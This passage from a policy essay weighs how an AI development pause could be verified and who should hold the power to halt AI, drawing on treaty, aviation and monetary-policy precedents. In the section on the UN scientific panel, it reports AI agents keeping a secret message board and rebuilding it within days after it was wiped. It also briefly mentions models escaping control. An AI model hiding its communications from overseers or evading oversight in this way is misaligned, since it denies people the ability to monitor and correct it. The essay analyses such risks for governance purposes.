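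Gan's standard for deterrence is also weak. At the start of the pause, a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheat in time is enough to make cheating unattractive on average. A government that cheats anyway succeeds 68 per cent of the time. Reducing that to 5 per cent would take about eight times as much monitoring, more than four times what the countries would pay for in his example.

Gan invented the payoffs and says no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and strategic control. When he uses the much higher risks from his simulation, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before then, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let a cheat win than resume development, and the cheat knows this. His dates are therefore not forecasts. His conclusion that the time to respond shrinks is more reliable, because it assumes only that computing power grows and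 that a cheat can use it.

Chips that pile up during a pause also affect what happens afterwards. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan finds that a 12-month pause reduces risk only if it starts in roughly the first 13 months of rapid progress. After that, keeping a dangerous model in use during the pause adds more risk than the pause later removes. This is a reason against waiting to pause until AI matches top human experts, although reaching that level more slowly would leave more time for safety research.

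### Could governments lose the power to stop?

Barnett, who works at MIRI, lists 15 developments that would make it harder for governments to restrain AI later. He considers five almost impossible to reverse: better training methods, new ways of building AI, training a catastrophically dangerous model, releasing such a model, and releasing a model that can survive without human help.

Controlling a dangerous model is much harder than preventing its training, because a few chips can run a model that took 100,000 chips to train. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Developers also make many copies during training. A government that deleted every copy it knew of still couldn't prove to a rival that none was left.

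Better training methods would gradually make the inspections useless, because inspectors look for huge data centres and training would no longer need them. These methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability by an estimated threefold to sixtyfold a year. A run that needs 100,000 chips today would need 1,000 in a little over four years at the slow rate, or in just over one year at the fast rate.

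Barnett therefore thinks that any pause of more than a few months would need limits on research as well as chips. Inspectors could interview researchers, and a secret programme might struggle to recruit leading scientists unnoticed. But developers are already automating research with AI, so interviews may stop being useful before any treaty is ready.

Nobody knows where the point of no return is, and Barnett recommends acting before it becomes clear. He suggests that governments track existing chips, require new ones to report their location, fund monitoring technology and keep chip production concentrated. He would also restrict chip sales to small buyers, who could instead rent computing power from large data centres.

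*The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, argues that the world can still govern how AI is used but may already have lost the power to stop its advance. That may be true of models whose weights are already public, but it seems too pessimistic about training new ones while so few companies can make the necessary chips.

Tracking chips is worthwhile even for governments that never want a pause, because it also helps them stop smuggling. Keeping chip production concentrated is more contentious. It makes inspection easier, but it also preserves the advantage of the United States and its allies, which China is trying to end by building its own chip industry. A small country that rents its computing power could lose access whenever the US government changed its mind, as foreign users of Fable 5 did in June.

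### What would make other countries join?

The most successful precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Miailhe emphasises how quickly evidence changed the negotiations. The Vienna Convention of 1985 set no binding limits. Seven weeks later, scientists published their discovery of the ozone hole, and within about two years governments had agreed to binding cuts.

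The protocol also pressed countries to join by restricting trade with those that hadn't. From 1990 members could not buy the main CFCs from non-members, and from 1993 they could not sell CFCs to non-members. They also stopped importing products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators, from non-members. A country that hadn't joined could avoid these restrictions if it showed that it was following the rules. From 1990 a fund helped poorer countries pay for the move away from CFCs. China joined in 1991, India and South Korea joined in 1992, and eventually every country in the United Nations joined.

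An AI agreement could copy both parts. Members would sell AI chips, chipmaking machines and cloud computing only to countries that accepted inspections. The threat of being cut off would be serious from the start, because the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands supply most of what a frontier data centre needs. In return for joining, members could get access to approved models and a share of a joint research centre. Miailhe suggests that middle-sized countries pool their computing power in this way, which would also give them more influence over the inspections.

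The comparison with CFCs has weaknesses. Chemical companies had substitutes for CFCs and could profit from selling them, whereas a country that gives up frontier AI has only older models to use instead. The trade restrictions worked best on countries that needed to buy or sell abroad. China already faces American controls on advanced chips and has responded by making its own, so a threat to cut off supplies would put less pressure on it than on Brazil. China also refines most of the world's rare earths, which chipmakers need, and could retaliate by withholding them.

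The protocol's record on cheating is also mixed. In 2018 scientists using air-monitoring stations reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the cheating was exposed. But detection that took six years would come too late to stop a secret AI programme that needed 12 months or less, and training a model leaves no chemical trace in the air.

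### Can rivals inspect each other?

The United States and the Soviet Union showed that enemies can agree to give up weapons and check each other's compliance. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, they destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by the middle of 1991. Each side declared its missiles and where it kept them. The other side checked the declaration on site, watched the missiles being destroyed, and could return at short notice for 13 years.

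American inspectors also lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia. The factory could still make a long-range missile whose first stage closely resembled that of a banned one, so the inspectors were allowed to X-ray large containers leaving the plant. Under a hardwired pause, inspectors at a chip factory would similarly have to tell permitted inference-only chips from banned training chips. They could test samples from each batch and wouldn't need to track every chip after it left the factory.

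Barnett sees the later START treaties on long-range weapons as further evidence that countries that deeply distrust each other can accept intrusive inspections. Finke suggests that fear of nuclear war led governments to accept inspections they might otherwise have refused. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to such a war at one in three or higher. If American and Chinese leaders don't fear AI in the same way, better inspection tools alone probably won't persuade them to accept inspections.

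Missiles are also easier to verify than AI. The 1987 treaty banned a whole class of them, so finding even one proved a breach, while a chip may be legal or illegal depending on what it is doing. AI models, unlike missiles, can be copied onto a portable drive. Both governments owned their missiles, but private companies own most AI chips and would worry about inspectors passing trade secrets to competitors. Gan also notes, from research on arms control, that the openness needed to prove compliance can expose a country to attack. His monitoring cost leaves this out, so it may be too low.

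Inspections under the missile treaty ended in 2001, as planned. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned missile. Russia denied it, and the two countries argued for five years before the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019. American officials who assessed verification for START in 1989 had distinguished between detecting a violation, judging whether it mattered and having time to respond. The United States had time to argue about the Russian missile for five years because it still had its other nuclear weapons. In Gan's example, a country that suspects a secret AI programme has 12 months at most.

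## Who should be trusted with the power to stop?

Someone has to judge the evidence of a secret programme abroad or a dangerous new model at home within months, or even days, and everyone else has to accept the answer. Five candidates have serious supporters: the developers, independent evaluators, a national regulator or elected leader, an international body, and an assembly of ordinary citizens.

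Whoever holds the power to stop should understand the technology, have nothing to gain from the decision, act quickly, answer to the people who would bear the consequences, and be able to make holdouts comply. No candidate does well on all five criteria.

| Candidate | Knowledge | Independence | Speed | Accountability | Reach over holdouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Best, for their own models | Poor | Minutes | Mostly to their owners | None |
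| Evaluators | Good where companies admit them | Depends on who pays | Days or weeks | Little | Only companies that admit them |
| Regulator or leader | Limited | Open to lobbying and politics | Days, once the law is in place | To voters and courts | Every developer in the country |
| International body | Depends on access | Free of any one company, but not of powerful states | Weeks or months | Indirect, through governments | Member states |
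| Citizens' assembly | Little at first | High, if the organisers are neutral | Months | Voters can't remove members | None of its own |

### The company that leads the race

A developer's staff can halt a failing training run within minutes. They know what the model was trained on, which tests it failed and which warnings managers overruled, all of which an outsider would need weeks to learn. Many choices that make a model safer, such as which training environments to filter, are also too small and too frequent for outsiders to approve.

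Dave Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that a company leading the race shouldn't set its pace. He thinks Amodei is sincere, but says every step in Amodei's September plan would benefit Anthropic, partly because the government would make rivals adopt testing that Anthropic already does. Karpf also expects Anthropic to revise the plan whenever it gets in the company's way.

Amodei's November essay calls for compulsory rules, so Karpf's description of him as someone who trusts the industry to regulate itself no longer fits well. But Diario TI reports that the essay also presents Anthropic's own measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, which is closer to what Karpf feared.

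His main point holds in any case, because a sincere executive can still have a conflict of interest. Karpf said in September that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. The company has since listed, and its shares rose about 9 per cent on the day it announced its training delay, according to Gupta in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors don't always punish caution and that a company might gain from asking for limits on everyone, whether or not the limits are wise.

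The conflict of interest matters much more when a company decides to continue than when it decides to stop. A company that halts its own work usually gives something up, so others have reason to believe it. Developers should therefore keep the power to stop their own work immediately, but someone else should be able to overrule a decision to continue.

### Evaluators and the people who pay them

Evaluators have the best claim to being both knowledgeable and independent. They have no model to sell, and those who work inside several companies can compare developers' safeguards, which no developer can do.

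Karpf doubts that this independence would last. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who does the same analysis alongside its staff for $80,000 will sooner or later apply for a job there. If Anthropic tops up the evaluator's salary, it is paying the person who judges it. Karpf compares this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and slightly more from consulting for it, so it had a lot to lose by objecting.

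Some remedies could come from banking. The law puts supervisors inside banks, and senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking a job at a bank they supervised. The shared fund that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose could pay evaluators properly.

Critics also point to personal ties. METR grew out of a research centre founded by Paul Christiano, a former colleague of Dario Amodei's at OpenAI. In 2017 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy disclosed that both men advised it and shared a house with its head, Holden Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. She is now Anthropic's president, and Karnofsky, her husband, joined the company in 2025. METR said in 2025 that it took no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it accepted free access to models and computing credits.

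Hot Air, a conservative American site, goes much further, alleging that Anthropic, its investors, its founders and people close to them directly control the institutions that would do the auditing. The documented ties don't establish that. Old friendships are a reason to also want evaluators from other backgrounds, but they don't show that anyone has changed a finding, and there is no known case of METR doing so for Anthropic.

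Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges, who makes the more easily checked criticism that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR's six people work at Anthropic only with the company's consent, so they can supply evidence for a stop but can't be relied on to order one.

### A government that answers to voters

Only a government can force every developer in its territory to stop, including one that doesn't believe the danger is real. Voters can remove its leaders, and courts can review its decisions. If a halt would deprive the public of new medicines and a mistake could kill many people, elected officials have a better claim to make that choice than anyone a company hires.

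One worry is regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the agency meant to restrain it. This can happen without bribery. Suppose a rule is worth $10 billion to a few large companies and costs 340 million Americans the same amount in total, or about $29 each. The companies will hire lobbyists, lawyers and former officials to argue for the rule, and almost nobody will spend time fighting it to save $29.

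Sacks has made this charge against Anthropic, and so has Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Hot Air published a more specific claim, that draft legislation Anthropic circulated in Congress would cover any model trained with 10²⁵ operations. By the same account, today's frontier models use about 10²⁷, so the draft would cover developers using a hundredth as much computing power as the leaders. If that is right, the draft is hard to reconcile with Amodei's assurance that he wants rules only for frontier companies.

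The usual remedy for regulatory capture is to give the agency less discretion, for example by writing the threshold into the statute and raising it as models grow. Refusing to regulate leaves the companies' influence in place, because they then decide for themselves, as most of them do now.

The power to stop AI could also be misused. Le Pogam complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch. Amodei has asked for limited grounds and a defined procedure, so the complaint is unfair to him, but the problem is real because AI is a general technology. Suspending a drug affects the patients who take it, while suspending a widely used model affects hospitals, newspapers, schools and political campaigns at once. A suspension order should therefore cover only the dangerous use where possible, state its reasons, and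 lapse unless a court renews it.

A government may also refuse to use the power. Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026) reports that President Trump dismissed the September warnings as exaggerated, and quotes him as saying, "Whoever wins AI wins." China's foreign ministry objected to "fearmongering". A leader who believes slowing down is the real danger will not order a halt, however good the evaluators' evidence is.

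#### Too late or too readily

Even a well-meaning regulator can act too late. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia and killed 189 people. The US aviation regulator had left much of the work of certifying the plane to Boeing's own employees. In December it estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it, but it let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second crash killed 157 people on 10 March 2019. The United States grounded the plane three days later, after China and the European Union had done so.

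Wrongly stopping something is harder to notice than wrongly allowing it. When a regulator approves a harmful medicine, the victims can be identified and can sue, but people who die waiting for a good medicine seldom know that earlier approval would have saved them. Rosenbacke and colleagues make a similar point about surgeons, who can keep their death rates down by refusing the sickest patients.

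An official's decision to halt AI development depends on what she expects people to blame her for. Suppose the public would want a halt whenever the chance of catastrophe is above 1 per cent. If she expects as much blame for a needless halt as for a missed catastrophe, she will wait until catastrophe is more likely than not. If she expects no blame for a needless halt, she will stop everything. A law can bring her decisions closer to what the public wants by requiring the agency to publish the losses each halt caused as well as the harm it may have prevented, and by protecting officials who made a reasonable decision on the evidence they had.

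Slowness in passing laws is another weakness of political institutions. In his June essay, Amodei compared them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. Institutions can use existing laws more quickly, as the order against Fable 5 showed.

### Assessing a risk and ordering a halt

A catastrophe would spread beyond the country that caused it, and Chinese voters have no say over an American regulator. An international body could in principle represent everyone at risk. It might also be the only authority that the United States and China would both accept, since neither would take orders from the other's officials.

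The United Nations already has a body that assesses the risk, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly set it up in 2025 with 40 expert members and a mandate to inform policy without prescribing it. Its first thematic brief, on 21 September, dealt with OpenAI's summer incidents. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the panel found that after OpenAI wiped the agents' secret message board, the agents built another within days of evaluations restarting. The panel concluded that stopping this incident gave no assurance that people could control more capable systems.

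The panel can't order OpenAI to do anything, and there are good reasons not to give it that power. If its findings led automatically to a halt, governments would fight over every sentence and try to appoint loyal members. Governments already approve the summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line, even though those summaries aren't binding. The United States opposed the appointment of the AI panel's members even though the panel can't order a halt. The brief also appeared about two months after the July audit that uncovered what the agents had been doing. That is quick for a scientific assessment, but far too slow for ordering a stop when agents can rebuild their network in days.

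In nuclear oversight, the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects and reports, while the UN Security Council can order a country to act. In July 2006 the Council demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium. Iran continued, and the Council imposed sanctions in December. Those orders were possible because no permanent member used its veto. The leading AI developers work in the United States and China, which both have vetoes, so the Council could not order a halt in either country unless that country agreed.

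A new body could use a different voting rule. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a surprise inspection of another, and the treaty's executive council can block it only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The same rule for AI would prevent any one powerful country from vetoing an inspection. But no member used the procedure in the convention's first 25 years, probably because a mistaken accusation would embarrass the accuser and invite one in return.

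### People chosen by lot

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), an essay by the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang, proposes a citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments. Landemore and Tang see two races, one between companies and one between countries, and they think the race with China gives American companies their best excuse for not slowing down. They believe both races are stag hunts, in which each side would cooperate if it trusted the others to do the same, so the participants need assurance more than force. Assurance requires verification and a witness every side believes. Evaluators can do the verifying, but they can't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government, if the companies being evaluated hire them and set the thresholds.

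An assembly would be a more credible witness because its members have no stake in who wins. That credibility helps only if both races are stag hunts, since a company in a prisoner's dilemma would keep racing even if it were assured that its rivals would stop.

#### How members would be chosen

In Landemore's general model, organisers choose members by lot from the whole population. They pay the members, cover costs such as childcare, and provide experts and facilitators. Landemore writes in *What If We Fired All the Politicians?* that members usually meet for a few weekends, and sometimes for months. A large enough group roughly mirrors the public in sex, age, income and opinion. For AI, she wants the group to reflect all of humanity. She and the philosopher John Tasioulas earlier suggested that an assembly with members from all over the world could join or replace OpenAI's appointed board,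 according to Democracy Without Borders.

A lottery that allocated seats by population would give China about 26 of 150 seats and the United States about six. This is fair by one standard, but it would make the US government very reluctant to obey the result. Chance also matters when the public is closely divided. If 52 per cent of the public favoured a pause, there would be about a 28 per cent chance that most members of a random group of 150 opposed it before discussion began. With 60 per cent support, that chance would be below 1 per cent.

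#### What they would decide

Landemore wants citizens to settle what AI is for, what it should never do and who should govern it. In August, Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, set out three tiers:

1. AI systems consult hundreds of millions of people online and produce a draft within months.
2. Participants discuss the draft with each other online, with AI facilitators, and correct it.
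3. Local and national assemblies, ideally with referendums, feed into a global assembly that the United Nations would convene. It could ratify, change or replace the earlier drafts.

No court would enforce the result. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments often violate but which still has influence. Countries that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research and favourable supplies of chips.

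The fast tier has a conflict of interest. It would run on ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI, so the companies whose pace is in question would ask the public about it and summarise the answers. Landemore accepts that this would have limited legitimacy. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 frontier models with survey respondents in 88 countries and found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average person's.

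#### What happens in an emergency

Even the fast tier takes months, which is too slow to respond to a model that has just escaped. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) offers a good solution. An assembly would decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and what officials may do in an emergency. When something went wrong, experts would diagnose it and officials would act within those limits. Citizens would then review whether the officials had acted legitimately.

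For example, an assembly might let a regulator suspend any training run for 30 days after a loss of control, but forbid it to shut down older models that hospitals rely on. The assembly's members would not need to understand the fault, and nobody would have to disclose a dangerous vulnerability to all 150 of them.

#### What existing assemblies have achieved

Politicians usually keep the final say over what citizens' assemblies propose. Belgium's German-speaking region has had a permanent citizens' council since 2019, and in Brussels 45 citizens sit with 15 members of parliament. But Internazionale's *Prove pratiche di democrazia* (2026) notes that such assemblies depend on political institutions for money and legitimacy, and that their proposals are often not binding. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that in November, after three months' work,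 about 150 randomly selected Europeans gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on democracy and technology. The Commission said the recommendations would inform its work.

A government may not keep its promise to listen to a citizens' assembly. In France, President Macron said he would pass on the proposals of the 2019–20 climate convention "without filter", but he then rejected three of them, and parliament weakened others. Ireland did better by putting its assembly's most important recommendation on abortion to a referendum, which passed in 2018 with 66 per cent of the vote.

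The Nation's *Can We Save Democracy?* raises a deeper objection, that Landemore's wider programme of replacing elected politicians would remove the democracy it is meant to save. People not picked by the lottery can't vote on who speaks for them or remove a member who decides badly. The objection is much weaker if an assembly only sets or recommends limits that elected lawmakers can change.

### What the public has said

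Polls are a cheaper way to consult people, though the answers depend heavily on the question. In April and May 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 American adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower AI development, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer such rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9 per cent chose speed.

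The question combined safety with data security, so some people may have been thinking mainly of their privacy. It also didn't mention China, and support would probably have been lower if it had warned that a slowdown might let China take the lead.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a pause, surveyed 2,000 American adults that autumn, and 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should not be built until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be built. Both polls predate the incidents of 2026, and neither result shows who Americans think should order a slowdown. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) cites a survey in which Americans preferred independent experts to both the federal government and industry for setting guardrails. People who trust experts to measure a risk may still want elected officials to decide what to do about it.

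### Splitting the job in three

Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that different parties already hold the ability to build AI, the ability to check it and the authority to stop it, with no structure connecting them. This caused trouble with the Fable 5 order, when Anthropic and the Commerce Department had no agreed standard for settling their dispute because nobody had set a tolerable level of risk beforehand.

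Deliberately dividing the decision among several bodies would fill that gap. Evaluators would measure what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. A legislature, perhaps advised by a citizens' assembly, would set the tolerable risk. A regulator would order a stop when a model exceeded it. This would keep evaluators from imposing their own attitude to risk and the regulator from inventing a standard to punish a company it disliked. Amodei's November plan divides the work less, since a qualified agency would both set the thresholds and block models that crossed them.

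Britain has run monetary policy this way since 1997. Official statisticians measure inflation, the government sets the target, and a committee at the Bank of England sets interest rates. This division prevents politicians from cutting rates before an election and the committee from choosing an easier target. But it doesn't guarantee a quick response. When the committee began to raise rates in December 2021, inflation was already 5.1 per cent against a target of 2, and it reached 11.1 per cent in October 2022. The same arrangement would be harder for AI, because people broadly accept the inflation figure, while experts disagree enormously about the chance of a catastrophe.

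Dividing the power to stop makes abuse less likely but inaction more likely. Suppose all three bodies must agree to a stop, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of failing to act on a real danger and a 10 per cent chance of approving an unjustified stop. Together they would approve an unjustified stop only 0.1 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for a single body, but they would act on a real danger only 73 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent.

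Good rules can close most of that gap. If lawmakers have already set the limit, only two bodies have to act during the emergency, and the chance of a stop rises to 81 per cent. If the stop also begins automatically unless the regulator refuses it in writing within three days, a regulator that hesitates can't prevent it, and the chance approaches 90 per cent. But a dishonest evaluator could then start an unjustified stop if the regulator wasn't paying attention.

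The calculation assumes that the bodies reach their views independently, which is hard to arrange. Tech Policy Press' *earning a social license for transformative ai* describes a council of 100 Americans who would serve for two years and choose three "constitutions", or sets of principles for AI models. The options would be drafted by others, including frontier developers. Members would first complete three months of training prepared by experts in government and industry. Even a perfectly representative council might therefore choose only among answers that the industry could accept. Citizens who set a limit on risk would need their own budget for experts, including some who think the whole project should stop.

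The same division might work between countries. The United States and China could accept measurements from a joint team of evaluators while each government kept the power to halt its own companies. This would be a much smaller concession than obeying a world regulator. If the evaluators reported a dangerous model in Shanghai and Beijing did nothing, however, Washington would have better evidence of the danger but still no power to stop it.
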